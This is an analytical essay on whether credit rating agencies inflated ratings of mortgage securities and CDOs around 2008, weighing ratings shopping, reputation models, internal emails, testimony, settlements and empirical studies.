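Pagano and Volpin (2010), in *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options*, put the fall in the value of top-rated RMBS between January 2007 and December 2008 at 70 percent. They treat this fall, together with the mass downgrades, as evidence that the original ratings greatly understated the risk, and they attribute the inflated ratings to issuer payment. But the 70 percent is based on the market price of insuring the securities against default during a panic, and market prices can fall much further than the payments investors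 eventually receive.

Figures on eventual defaults come from Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, who combined what Moody's and S&P had reported to the SEC on securities rated in 2006:

| Rating in 2006 | RMBS in default by 2016 | CDOs in default by 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prime (the top grade) | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

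The table doesn't show how much more investors lost on top-rated mortgage CDOs than on top-rated RMBS, so the CDOs' lower default rate does not necessarily contradict Foote and colleagues. A AAA tranche that loses 7 percent of its money counts as one default, and so does one that loses everything. The CDO column also does not separate CDOs of mortgage securities from CDOs of other debts.

The gap that Foote and colleagues describe supports the honest-error explanation in one respect. One forecasting mistake could leave the top tranches of an RMBS almost unharmed and wipe out those of a CDO, even if the agency was no less honest about the CDO. An agency could therefore sincerely give a AAA to something that becomes worthless within two years.

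The gap doesn't show why the original mistake was made, because a CDO's structure would magnify a small favour to an issuer just as much as a small honest error. Agencies might also have bent their ratings more for CDOs, which could bring in much higher fees. The gap is therefore better evidence that the original mistake could have been small than that it was honest.

Might the agencies simply have been unlucky? All these securities depended on house prices, so a single crash could sink most of them.

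According to Mandel, S&P's own scale required a AAA security to withstand a downturn like the Great Depression, and the crash of 2008 was less severe. Pagano and Volpin quote S&P's 2007 assurance to investors that a AAA securitized issue should have the same credit quality as a AAA company bond. Fitch's historical ten-year default rate for AAA company bonds was 0.19 percent, compared with 22 percent for top-rated residential mortgage-backed securities in Mandel's table. Bad luck may account for part of that difference, but the grades did not meet S&P's standard.

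### A defence of issuer payment

Mandel is chief economic strategist at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute published his report while the SEC was considering other ways to pay the rating agencies. The report has no information about who funded it.

He argues that the ratings worked even in the crisis, because securities with higher grades defaulted less often. Agencies can't foresee how deep a downturn will be, he writes, so we can reasonably expect them only to rank the risks within a sector. The table does show that the agencies ranked mortgage securities in roughly the right order, so the grades weren't worthless. But an agency that made every grade somewhat too generous would also preserve the order, so the ranking is little evidence for or against bending. Many investors also needed more than a ranking. A pension fund that could hold only investment-grade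 debt needed to know that the grade meant the same for a mortgage security as for a company bond.

Mandel also thinks that reputation and openness keep the agencies honest. They know that every boom ends and that investigators will then go through their decisions, so they have a strong reason not to cut corners. They publish their methods, and he suggests judging them on whether they follow these rather than on how the securities perform. This is fair to an agency that meets with bad luck, but it would also excuse one that had built a convenient assumption into the published method. Fitch could have followed its model exactly and still have depended on prices that never fell. (An agency that raised grades above what its own model supported would fail Mandel's test, and sincere modelling error couldn't explain that either.)

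Mandel's most persuasive argument is that nobody has found a clearly better arrangement than having issuers pay. If investors paid, they would want harsh initial grades, which make bonds cheaper to buy, and slow downgrades, which make their existing holdings look better. If a public body assigned agencies to issuers at random, an agency would get the same amount of work however careless it was. He may be right, but having issuers pay could still have made ratings more lenient before 2008.

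## How issuers' choice of rater inflates ratings

An issuer that pays for its ratings also chooses which agencies supply them. This choice can make published ratings too generous even if every analyst is honest.

### Choosing among honest ratings

Suppose two agencies, neither of which favours the issuer, each independently have an even chance of grading a security one step too high or one step too low. The issuer sees both provisional grades and publishes only the better one, a practice called ratings shopping. The published grade is too low only if both agencies were too strict, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is one step too high, so on average it is half a step too high. If the issuer can ask three agencies, the average excess rises to three quarters of a step.

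Real errors vary in size. Let $q$ be the security's true quality, and let agency $i$ report $q + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The best report then exceeds the truth, on average, by

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56s \ \text{ with two agencies,} \qquad \frac{3s}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.85s \ \text{ with three.}$$

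A fourth agency would raise the excess to about $1.03s$. (The same arithmetic would apply to an AI developer that commissioned three evaluations and published one.)

Issuers of mortgage securities usually wanted two ratings, which limits the inflation from shopping. If an issuer publishes the highest two of three ratings, the lower one published is the middle rating, which is right on average. A cautious investor who always goes by the lower rating would therefore not be misled, but would lose a safety margin, because the lower of two ratings that nobody had selected would be $0.56s$ too strict on average.

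Issuers who shop for ratings exploit only the disagreements between agencies. If all three agencies relied on the same optimistic forecast of house prices, they made the same mistake, and an issuer gained nothing by choosing among them. So $s$ measures the errors the agencies do not share.

These imaginary agencies make only honest errors, yet the published ratings favour the issuers. So when the payer can choose its certifier, errors that mostly favour the payer are weaker evidence that the certifier bent its judgement. The ratings that issuers turned down would help show whether agencies bent their ratings or issuers simply chose the favourable ones, but those ratings stayed private.

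*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models three sources of conflict, one of which is issuers' ability to buy only the most favourable ratings. The paper quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, who acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". He added that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal but had not been hired to rate it.

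Issuers had more opportunity to shop for ratings on mortgage securities than on company bonds. S&P and Moody's rated almost every rated company bond, but a subprime security with two ratings could get them from any two of the three agencies. The share of subprime deals with only two ratings rose substantially after 2005. Bolton and colleagues caution that although this shows issuers could shop for ratings, it doesn't show that they did.

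### Why complexity matters

Shopping did little harm to ratings in the 1980s, although issuers were already paying for them, and upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis. In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that shopping became a problem because securities had become more complex. Agencies nearly agree about a simple security, so an issuer gains little by shopping. They disagree more about a complex one, so both $s$ and the bias are larger. If $s$ is a fifth of a grade for an ordinary company bond, the best of three ratings is about a sixth of a grade too high. If $s$ is two grades for a CDO, the best of three is 1.7 grades too high.

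CDOs could easily have widened the disagreement that much. In the earlier example of a CDO built from middle tranches, two agencies that honestly disagreed about the bonds' default rate by a factor of two would have disagreed about the senior tranche by a factor of about 14.

The agencies often gave the same tranche the same AAA, but they could still disagree about how large that tranche should be. Suppose three agencies honestly require cushions of 25, 30 and 35 percent below the AAA tranche of a $1 billion pool. An arranger can sell $750 million of AAA securities if it needs one rating, $700 million if it needs two and only $650 million if it needs all three.

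Each grade covers a range of risks, so an arranger could also design a tranche that only just attained the grade it wanted. Pagano and Volpin point out that agencies could advise issuers how to do this. Tranches would then cluster at the weak end of each grade. An investor who assumed that a typical AAA security was in the middle of the AAA range would underestimate the risk of these tranches, even if each one met the agency's standard.

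### Whether buyers allow for it

A buyer who knows that the issuer asked two agencies and published only the higher rating can mark that rating down by $0.56s$. The price is then right on average, but the buyer has less information than both ratings would give. The marked-down rating has a typical error of $0.83s$, compared with $0.71s$ for the average of the two. The buyer also has to guess how many agencies the issuer asked, and one who assumes two when the answer is three overrates the security by $0.28s$ on average. If buyers mark down every single rating, they also mark down issuers that asked only one agency, which gives those issuers a reason to start shopping.

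A lower price does not change who may hold the security, because the rules for banks and funds are based on its published rating.

If buyers take the grade at face value, they overpay, especially for securities on which agencies disagree most, so issuers gain from making securities harder to value. Pagano and Volpin suggest that issuers also gain from publishing less detail, because unsophisticated buyers worry less about losing money to better-informed ones when nobody has much information.

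Pagano and Volpin (2009), in *Credit Ratings Failures*, an early version of their paper, describe a subprime deal that Goldman Sachs arranged in 2006 with 3,949 loans worth $881 million. The prospectus ran to 555 pages, but only 20 of them covered the loans, and those gave just averages and other summary figures. Commercial databases covered more than 90 percent of the market loan by loan, but a subscription cost over $1 million a year and required skilled analysts, so most investors did without.

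Prices suggest that buyers of AAA mortgage securities relied on the rating more than other buyers did. Bolton and colleagues summarize a 2009 study by Manuel Adelino, who compared the interest that mortgage securities paid at issue with how they later performed. Below AAA, securities that paid more interest did perform worse, so their buyers had some information beyond the rating. Among AAA securities, the interest rate did not predict later performance. Buyers may have believed the AAA rating, or they may have distrusted all AAA mortgage securities equally and demanded the same extra interest on each.

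If issuers shop for ratings, securities with few ratings should also perform worse later, because they are more likely to have failed to win the others. The evidence is mixed. Two studies that Bolton and colleagues cite found more frequent and larger downgrades among structured securities with a single rating, but in one of them only about 1 percent of the deals had a single rating. A study of CDOs by Griffin and Tang found no evidence that those with more ratings had fewer defaults.

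### When an agency inflates its own grade

The agencies described so far would all rather lose a deal than change a grade. Bolton and colleagues also model an agency that may knowingly inflate its ratings. In this model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, and bad ones default with probability $p$. The agency's analysis identifies the type correctly with probability $e$, which is more than one half. The issuer pays a fee $\phi$ if it publishes the rating, and it never buys a bad rating.

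If an investment with a good rating defaults, investors find out whether the agency's own analysis had shown the investment to be bad. If so, they ignore the agency from then on, and it loses its future profits, worth $\rho$ today.

Suppose the analysis comes out bad. An agency that admits this gets no fee and keeps $\rho$. An agency that calls the investment good gets $\phi$, and loses $\rho$ only if the analysis was right and the investment then defaults, which has probability $ep$. It does better by inflating if

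$$\phi > e\,p\,\rho$$

In a hypothetical case, a rating agency's analysis is right 90 percent of the time, bad investments default 20 percent of the time, and the agency's future profits are worth $10 million. Its expected loss from inflating a rating is 0.9 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $1.8 million. The agency inflates the rating if the fee is higher than that.

The fee depends on how many buyers are trusting, meaning that they take ratings at face value. The other buyers are sophisticated and understand that a grade the agency gives to everything carries no information, so they refuse to pay extra for it. An issuer with an inflated rating therefore sells only to the trusting buyers, who each buy two units instead of one. If there is only one agency, the most it can charge for an inflated rating is

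$$\phi = 2\alpha V_G - V_0$$

where $\alpha$ is the trusting share of buyers, $V_G$ is what the issuer would make by selling one unit of a believed "good" investment to every buyer, and $V_0$ is what it would make by selling one unrated unit to every buyer. Let $V_0$ be $10 million and $V_G$ be $7 million. ($V_G$ is lower because the issuer has to cut its price to tempt buyers into a second unit.) If 80 percent of buyers are trusting, an inflated rating is worth $1.2 million to the issuer, which is less than the agency's expected loss of $1.8 million, so the agency stays honest. If 90 percent are trusting, the rating is worth $2.6 million and the agency inflates.

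Buyers can trust ratings without being foolish. Bolton and colleagues give the example of pension fund managers whose pay depends only slightly on how their investments perform. Pagano and Volpin add that inflating ratings can be profitable even if every buyer is rational, provided that rules force buyers to hold highly rated securities and such securities are scarce. In *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments*, Goldstein and Huang (2020) model rational creditors who know that the agency inflates its ratings but still learn something from them.

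### Booms and the value of a reputation

Few investments default in a boom, so an agency that inflates ratings is less likely to get caught. If $p$ falls from 20 to 10 percent in the invented case, the expected loss halves to $0.9 million, and a fee of $1.2 million makes inflating the rating profitable. Buyers also have less reason to check ratings when nearly everything performs well, so more of them trust the ratings and the fee rises.

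A boom can also discourage inflated ratings, because an agency that expects more business later would lose it if investors stopped believing its ratings. Bolton and colleagues examine this with a two-period model. In the last period, the agency always inflates its ratings, since it has no future business to lose. In the first, it inflates them if later profits are worth less than $1/(ep)$ times current profits, or about 5.6 times with the numbers above. Later profits might reach that level in a young market with years of growth ahead, but would not in a market near its peak.

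Ratings can become less accurate in a boom without being inflated. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, include competition for analysts among the things that change with the economy. If banks hire away an agency's best analysts when business is good, the agency will make more unintentional errors, whoever pays it. But those errors should make some ratings too high and others too low, unless the remaining analysts share an optimistic assumption.

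The model assumes that investors recognize every inflated rating that ends in default and then abandon the agency completely. Bolton and colleagues themselves call the first assumption "somewhat extreme." If a large agency's future profits were worth $1 billion, one inflated rating would carry an expected loss of $180 million, far more than any fee on S&P's schedule. Taken literally, the condition implies that a large agency would never inflate a rating.

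But if investors can establish inflation after only 1 default in 100, and the agency then loses 5 percent of its future profits, the expected loss shrinks to $90,000. That is less than the roughly $137,000 that S&P earned on its average mortgage deal in 2006. The result depends on how often investors notice inflation, and Lynch thought they might notice only the most blatant cases.

The fall in Moody's earnings gives a rough idea of the punishment. Pagano and Volpin report that its earnings before interest and tax fell from $1,439 million in the third quarter of 2007 to $683 million two years later. Some of the fall came from the collapse of the mortgage securities market, which would have hurt an agency with a perfect record too. Even at that low point, Moody's return on assets was 40 percent, compared with 6 percent at the financial publisher Reuters.

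Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examined the agencies' claim that concern for their reputation kept them from being lax. They concluded that reputation restrains an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products such as CDOs. An agency that earns most of its income from rating company bonds would risk that income for a modest gain if it inflated CDO ratings. As the CDO business grows, so does the gain, and the income at risk becomes smaller in comparison. By 2006, structured finance supplied 44 percent of Moody's revenue and company bonds 32 percent. The model doesn't establish that 44 percent was too much, but Moody's was moving toward the point where, in the model, reputation no longer restrains an agency.

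Mathis and colleagues also found that an agency may go through cycles, rating accurately until investors trust it and then using that trust to sell inflated ratings. In such a cycle, an agency's good record does little to protect investors, because the record makes inflated ratings profitable.

### Does competition make ratings worse?

A second rating agency helps issuers, who are the paying customers, by giving them another grade to choose from. But Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies leave investors and issuers, taken together, worse off than one honest agency does, because the issuer has more chances to hide a bad report from trusting investors. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings.

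The effect of competition on honesty is less clear. When two agencies compete, neither can charge as much for an inflated rating as a single agency could, because a second good grade adds less than the first. This makes inflation less attractive. But each agency also has less future profit to lose if inflating ratings damages its reputation.

In *Reputation and competition*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2011, Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's share of the company bond ratings market in different industries to measure how much competition S&P and Moody's faced. Where Fitch's share grew, ratings rose and became less informative. Shopping can't easily explain this, since S&P and Moody's rated nearly all these bonds anyway. Tighter budgets might explain why ratings became less informative, but not obviously why they rose. Together, the two changes look more like agencies loosening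 their standards to keep business, which economists call catering.

However, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann found that issuers often used a Fitch rating to break a tie when S&P and Moody's disagreed. Fitch would then grow fastest in industries where the other two already found companies hard to rate, and that difficulty, rather than competition from Fitch, could have made their ratings less informative. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question, accounted for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The case that competition inflated company bond ratings is therefore a good deal weaker than the original study suggested.

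Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) tried to distinguish shopping from catering in CDO ratings. They found that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated AAA by only one, even though investors had paid extra for the second rating. If issuers had merely shopped among honest agencies, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer, because they had passed two tests. The agencies also adjusted ratings upwards, beyond what their own models supported, when their rival's assumptions were more lenient. Both findings suggest that the agencies catered to issuers.

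Arrangers may have sought two ratings for the deals that worried buyers most, which would explain the defaults without catering. The adjustments might also be innocent if analysts were honestly reconsidering after learning that a competent rival saw less risk. Honest analysts would revise downwards as readily when a rival saw more risk, but in the earlier work by Griffin and Tang, which Bolton and colleagues summarize, the adjustments were overwhelmingly upward. The amount they added to the AAA tranche grew from 6 percent in 2003 to 18.2 percent in 2007, and larger adjustments were associated with more downgrades later.

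Those adjustments added an average of $12.58 million to the value of a CDO, about 17 times S&P's highest listed fee for rating one, $750,000. That gave arrangers good reason to look for an agency that would make such adjustments, and the agency could keep their business without charging extra.

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three agencies to agree that issuers would pay for an initial analysis whether or not they used the rating. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, paying in advance removes the reward for inflating ratings but leaves issuers free to shop around, so Bolton and colleagues would also require agencies to publish every rating that an issuer commissions. Even with both rules, an agency that has already collected its fee has less reason to work hard on the analysis. Pagano and Volpin warn that the two rules may also fail if issuers return to whichever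 agency has the most lenient model.

### How little the courts added

Lawsuits could have made up for a weak concern about reputation. If an agency that investors caught inflating also had to pay damages $D$, it would inflate only if

$$\phi > e\,p\,(\rho + D)$$

In the case where 90 percent of buyers are trusting, damages of about $4.4 million would be enough to keep the agency honest. That is less than a tenth of the $50 million that AAA holders lost in the earlier example of a $1 billion pool.

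Before 2010, the agencies could expect $D$ to be close to zero. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue auditors and other experts over misstatements in the documents behind a public sale of securities, but an SEC rule exempted the recognized rating agencies. The agencies usually defeated other lawsuits with a First Amendment defence that treated them as financial publishers. To overcome it, an investor generally had to show that the agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, so an agency that had merely failed to investigate was fairly safe.

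The title of law professor Partnoy's 1999 paper, *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, refers to two film critics. Critics aren't liable to audiences for praising a dull film, but studios don't usually pay them for each review, as issuers pay rating agencies. Nor does any regulator limit audiences to well-reviewed films, as regulators limit some investors to highly rated bonds. Partnoy later noted that if the agencies were ordinary publishers, it would be hard to explain why Moody's was so much more profitable than Reuters or Dow Jones. In 2009, a federal judge in New York refused to apply the agencies' free-speech defence to ratings that had gone only to a select group of investors.

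In July 2010, the Dodd–Frank Act removed the agencies' exemption from Section 11. Issuers now needed an agency's consent to cite its rating in their sale documents, and an agency that consented could be sued as an expert. The three large agencies refused. SEC rules required issuers of publicly sold asset-backed securities to disclose the ratings in those documents, so new sales could not go ahead. Within days, the SEC told Ford Motor Credit, which sold bonds backed by car loans, that it would not take action if the company left the ratings out. In November the SEC extended that relief indefinitely, and the agencies kept rating the securities without the new liability.

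An agency that believed its own ratings might also have refused, so the refusal does not prove that the agencies doubted theirs. If an agency faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 million judgment on each deal, the expected cost would be $100,000 per deal, or most of what S&P had earned on an average mortgage deal in 2006. Section 11 excuses an expert who made a reasonable investigation, but an agency that accepted issuers' loan data without checking it would have had trouble showing that it had made one.

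## Evidence that rating agencies bent to issuers

The models of Bolton and colleagues show when an agency would profit from inflating its ratings. To find out whether any agency had inflated them, investigators read the agencies' emails and questioned former staff, and economists compared thousands of ratings across issuers.

### Emails about market share

In the SEC's announcement of its *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008), Lori Richards, who ran the examinations office, said her staff had found shortcomings in the rating process at every firm they examined. All the firms agreed to reforms. The shortcomings alone don't establish that the agencies favoured issuers, because a careless process can make ratings too strict as well as too lenient.

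Carl Levin, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and Tom Coburn, its senior Republican, jointly released the subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. It attributes the inaccurate ratings to the pursuit of market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models and too few staff. Bad models and understaffing can cause honest errors, so the case that agencies bent to issuers depends mostly on the evidence about market share and pressure.

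In a 2004 email, S&P managers arranged to discuss changing the criteria for rating CDOs of real estate assets "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals", an unusually direct statement of motive. A lost deal shows only that the issuer preferred a rival's terms, and issuers prefer lenient ratings whether or not they are accurate, though an agency can learn something from a rival that sees less risk. The email doesn't show that S&P later loosened the criteria, or that the old criteria were right.

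A year later, someone at S&P wrote that the firm's model needed adjusting for the higher risks of subprime loans. Frank Parisi, a director in mortgage research, replied that S&P could have released a different version of LEVELS, its mortgage model. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* presents this as an example of S&P putting revenue ahead of rating quality. If S&P held back a stricter model to protect its market share, it inflated every subprime rating that model would have lowered, even if the analysts using the old model believed its results.

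Moody's evidently did not always ease its standards as much as its rivals did. In 2003 Brian Clarkson, who later became its president, reported that the share of commercial mortgage securities it rated had fallen from 84 to 75 percent in a year, mainly because competitors had eased their standards. He still praised the team rating these securities for meeting its 75 percent target. But he also wrote that the team rating CDOs, whose share had slipped by about two points to 96 percent, was considering whether to "refine" its approach to the kinds of security it had not been rating.

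In October 2007, Moody's emailed the managing directors of its CDO group that their share of deals had dropped from more than 98 percent to 94 percent, and asked whether this was a reason for concern. Moody's downgraded almost 1,500 CDO securities in the last three months of that year. Eric Kolchinsky, who had been one of the managers in charge of rating subprime CDOs at Moody's, described an unspoken understanding that managers who lost market share would lose their jobs.

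These figures can support either side. Issuers could hardly do without an agency that rated 98 percent of CDOs, so Moody's could probably have been stricter without losing much business. But it may have reached 98 percent because it was almost never strict enough to lose a deal. The downgrades at least show that concern about market share did not stop Moody's from lowering ratings once the losses were obvious.

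### What the agencies knew about the loans

S&P employees wrote bluntly about the mortgage market well before the mass downgrades of July 2007. In August 2006, a director in the group that evaluated loan servicers (the companies that collect mortgage payments) referred to "rampant appraisal and underwriting fraud". Later, an employee reported that the head of S&P's surveillance group was seeing losses on individual loans "as bad as high 40's – low 50%". The employee wanted to publish the data but thought it might be "too much of a powder keg". In October, another director in the servicer group expected things to get "mighty ugly next year".

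Those percentages probably describe the share of the balance lost on loans that defaulted. If a model assumed a 40 percent loss on each foreclosure and the true loss was 50 percent, the pool's expected loss would be a quarter higher than the model's estimate.

Many of these employees evaluated servicers rather than rating securities, and several were only reacting to a news article. The head of surveillance is harder to dismiss, because her group's job was to check securities that S&P had already rated. But the employee who mentioned the powder keg didn't say who would be upset. It could have been issuers, or investors who might panic.

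The agencies also warned the public. Moody's chief executive testified that the firm had published warnings about mortgage securities since July 2003 and had adjusted its assumptions. In September 2005, S&P published a report on the housing market called "Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?" A firm that set out to deceive investors would be unlikely to publish such warnings. However, a general warning put little of an agency's business at risk, because it did not stop any particular deal from getting the grade it needed, and investors' rules referred only to the grades.

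The rating agencies made two separate mistakes. They underestimated the risk of a nationwide plunge in house prices, and they failed to account for loan data becoming less reliable. In 2004, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, also thought such a plunge unlikely. But the FBI was already warning that mortgage fraud could become a national epidemic, and in 2005 the regulator of national banks reported a net loosening of consumer lending standards for the first time in its 11 annual surveys. An agency could therefore see that loan data were getting less reliable even if it didn't expect house prices to fall.

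Between January 2007 and January 2009, the share prices of Moody's and of S&P's parent company fell by nearly 70 percent, though shares in general also fell heavily. This is some evidence that the agencies' mistakes were honest, because a firm that understood the danger would have wanted to avoid it. It is weaker evidence about individual managers, because one who lost the job in 2005 for missing a market share target would not have benefited in 2008 from the firm's good reputation.

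### Analysts whom bankers found difficult

Several former Moody's analysts told the subcommittee that the firm had been academic and conservative until about 2000, when it began to care more about market share and "servicing the client". They associated the change with Clarkson's rise. In 1995 a journalist had written that company treasurers would probably rank rating agencies somewhere between a trip to the dentist and a tax audit. Issuers were already paying for ratings by then, so the payment model alone can't explain the change.

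Some documents from the time support the analysts' recollections. The head of structured finance in Moody's Paris office wrote in March 2000 that she was leaving partly because she could see no strategy except to maximize market share and profit margins "with insufficient resources". In a 2002 staff survey, most respondents listed high-quality ratings among the structured finance group's aims, along with revenue, market share and good relationships with issuers and investors. Most also agreed that completing deals came first in daily work.

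Richard Michalek, a former senior analyst, testified that Clarkson had asked the investment banks which analysts were particularly difficult or particularly valuable. Michalek said he was one of two the banks had called difficult, because he made too many comments on deal documents. He said Clarkson told him about another analyst he had fired after numerous complaints of extreme conservatism, rigidity and insensitivity to clients, then asked why he shouldn't fire Michalek too. Mark Froeba, a former senior vice president, testified that people at Moody's heard of whole groups of analysts losing their jobs for describing risks accurately.

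Bankers complain only about analysts who are too strict, so removing those analysts would have made Moody's more lenient, even if the remaining analysts were sincere and every complaint was fair. Some complaints may have been fair, since a rigid analyst can also be a bad one. Michalek was also describing one side of a private conversation, and former employees may hold grudges.

The testimony is good evidence that Moody's as a firm bent to issuers, but weak evidence of how much, because it doesn't establish how many analysts Moody's removed or how the ratings would have differed if they had stayed.

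A bank can also influence an analyst by being a possible employer. *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2013) cites a study by Cornaggia and colleagues of analysts who left their agencies to work for firms they had rated. These analysts had become more favourable to their future employers before they left. The pattern doesn't have to involve a deal, since an analyst who came to admire a firm might both rate it highly and want to work there.

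### Better ratings for better customers

Efing and Hau tested whether a rating agency graded a bank's securities more generously when that bank gave it more business. They used more than 6,600 tranche ratings by the three large agencies, covering European mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities from 1999 to 2011. They treated each agency's ratings of a deal as one observation, for a total of 1,501.

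To compare deals with different tranches, they converted each rating into the extra interest the market typically charged for it, then averaged over the deal. Suppose buyers want an extra 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on an AAA tranche, 50 on an A tranche and 150 on a BBB tranche. A deal that is 80 percent AAA, 15 percent A and 5 percent BBB scores 8 + 7.5 + 7.5, or 23 basis points. If the agency rates another 5 percent of the deal AAA instead of A, the score falls to 21.

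They then measured how much securitization business each issuer could take away from each agency. When that amount was two standard deviations larger, the deal's score was nine basis points lower, a reduction of 75 percent. On a €1 billion deal, that reduction would save the issuer €900,000 a year if buyers accepted the grades. The effect was twice as large for the riskiest tenth of deals as for the rest. Most of it occurred in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, and the effect was statistically insignificant before and after those years.

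Large issuers may have got better ratings because they sold better securities, so Efing and Hau accounted for differences in quality in two ways. They controlled for each issuer's average quality, in effect testing whether the same bank got better ratings where and when it brought an agency more business. They also controlled for each deal's reserves and guarantees, and for the share of its loans that were behind on payments nine months after the sale.

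Ratings shopping is harder to exclude. If Moody's model happened to produce higher ratings for one bank's loans and S&P's model for another's, each bank would take its deals to the agency that rated them higher. Each agency would then give its best ratings to its biggest customers without favouring anyone. Allowing for the average quality of each issuer doesn't remove this effect. The timing doesn't rule out shopping either, because Efing and Hau found signs of it in 2004 to 2006. Deals with a single rating had better grades in those years than deals with several, which suggests that issuers were hiding the worse grades.

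Two papers by He, Qian and Strahan, which Efing and Hau discuss, examined large issuers of US mortgage securities. The 2011 paper found that agencies rated a larger share of a deal AAA if a large issuer had structured it, but it did not control for loan quality as Efing and Hau later did. The 2012 paper found that investors demanded more interest on large issuers' securities, as they would if they suspected that agencies rated those issuers' deals generously. However, large issuers' deals might have been more likely to fail in a general recession. Investors charge for that risk, but a rating is supposed to measure only how likely a default is, so the ratings could have been accurate and the higher interest justified.

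Shopping can't explain the upward adjustments that Griffin and Tang found in CDO ratings, because the agency was departing from its own model. The best innocent explanation is that experienced analysts were correcting for things the model left out. The later downgrades of heavily adjusted deals are evidence against this, but not conclusive evidence, because the agencies also decided on the downgrades. An agency that went back to its model after the crash would have made the largest cuts to the ratings it had adjusted most, whatever its original reason for adjusting them.

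### What the agencies acknowledged

S&P paid $1.375 billion in February 2015 to settle with the US Department of Justice, and Moody's paid $864 million in January 2017. S&P's payment was about five times what it had earned in 2006 from rating mortgage securities and related collateralized debt obligations, and Moody's payment was a little over three times what it had earned from the same work that year.

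Herpfer and Maturana's *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* reports that both agencies explicitly acknowledged failing to follow their own standards when rating these securities. The statements of facts that accompanied the settlements indicate that both departed from their methods without telling investors, and that both avoided downgrading securities that were doing badly because downgrades could hurt their business.

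S&P had earlier defended itself by saying that it misjudged the housing market, as many others did. That might explain why its method was wrong, but not why it secretly departed from that method. These ratings also fail Mandel's test of whether an agency followed its published methods.

The acknowledgements are limited as evidence. A company may accept unflattering wording to end an expensive case. The cases were settled, so no court decided whether either agency had committed fraud. We also can't tell from a general admission how many ratings were affected, or by how much.

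### Slow downgrades when a downgrade costs the client

The settlements were also meant to change how the agencies behaved. This is hard to test with mortgage securities because the market for those without government backing had almost disappeared after the crisis. Herpfer and Maturana instead studied corporate bank loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls.

Walt Disney took out a loan of this kind in 2005, a credit line of up to $2.25 billion. If S&P had cut Disney's rating from A+ to A, Disney would have paid nothing extra, because both grades carried the same interest rate. A cut from A to A- would have added one basis point to the rate, or up to $225,000 a year. An agency that ignored its client's interests would have been no more reluctant to make the second cut than the first.

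The sample covered 1,988 loans to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. On average, a borrower had a 2.57 percent chance of a downgrade in any quarter. When a one-step downgrade would have been more expensive by one standard deviation (about 12 basis points), that chance was 0.67 percentage points lower, or about 19 downgrades per 1,000 loans each quarter instead of 26. Comparing different quarters of the same loan showed a larger reduction of 1.43 points. The agencies also took about 155 days longer to make the more expensive downgrades.

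Ratings shopping can't easily explain this result, because the comparison uses changes in a company's rating after it has taken out the loan. Agencies were also most reluctant to downgrade when their own rating determined the interest rate. Herpfer and Maturana found no such pattern when they ran the same test on loans whose interest depended on accounting ratios instead of ratings.

Companies facing an expensive downgrade may have worked harder to hide bad news. To test this, Herpfer and Maturana looked at the collapse in commodity prices in 2014 and 2015, when oil and mining companies could not have hidden their troubles. The agencies still mostly downgraded those for which a downgrade cost little, but the sample contained only 16 downgrades of oil and mining companies during the collapse.

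The effect was about the same after leaving out the first two years of each loan. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that managers accepted steeper penalties because they expected their company to do well and so did not expect to pay them. In that case, the effect should have faded as the managers' inside knowledge went out of date.

An agency could also have hesitated to downgrade a company because a higher interest bill would itself weaken the company, but the agencies' guidelines tell analysts to ignore such effects. If the agencies had been more cautious about expensive downgrades, they should also have reversed fewer of them later, and there was no sign of this.

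The evidence on upgrades is weaker. An agency that wanted to please its clients should have been quicker to upgrade a company when the upgrade would lower the company's interest rate. This effect was statistically insignificant in the full sample and only marginally significant among the loans best suited to the test.

The banks that made these loans seem to have expected the agencies to be slow to downgrade. They charged the same borrower about four basis points more at the start when the penalties for a downgrade were steeper, although steeper penalties should protect the lender better. Investors who later bought the loans from the banks apparently made less allowance for this delay, but only 75 of the loans had usable prices.

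Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies became less reluctant to make expensive downgrades after S&P's settlement. But their data end in December 2016, before Moody's settled, so they had less than two years to detect a change in a rare event. Their year-by-year results are more informative. The agencies' reluctance stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016, through the crisis and the lawsuits that followed.

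The pattern in company loans held steady for 15 years, which doesn't quite fit the view that bending depends on incentives. In Efing and Hau's study, agencies favoured large customers during the boom and then stopped, as models of reputation predict. This difference may arise because company loans were a steadier business. But the steady pattern could also come from some feature of the loans unrelated to who pays the agency.

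Other evidence suggests that the problem outlasted the crisis. Herpfer and Maturana cite a 2022 paper by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen that found inflated ratings of municipal bonds. They also note that the SEC alleged in 2022 that catering to issuers had returned once the market for mortgage securities recovered.

### Which ratings were honest errors

The agencies' forecast of house prices looks like an honest mistake, at least until prices began to fall in 2006, because people who had no ratings to sell made the same one. That mistake, magnified by the structure of CDOs, probably accounts for much of the damage to their top tranches.

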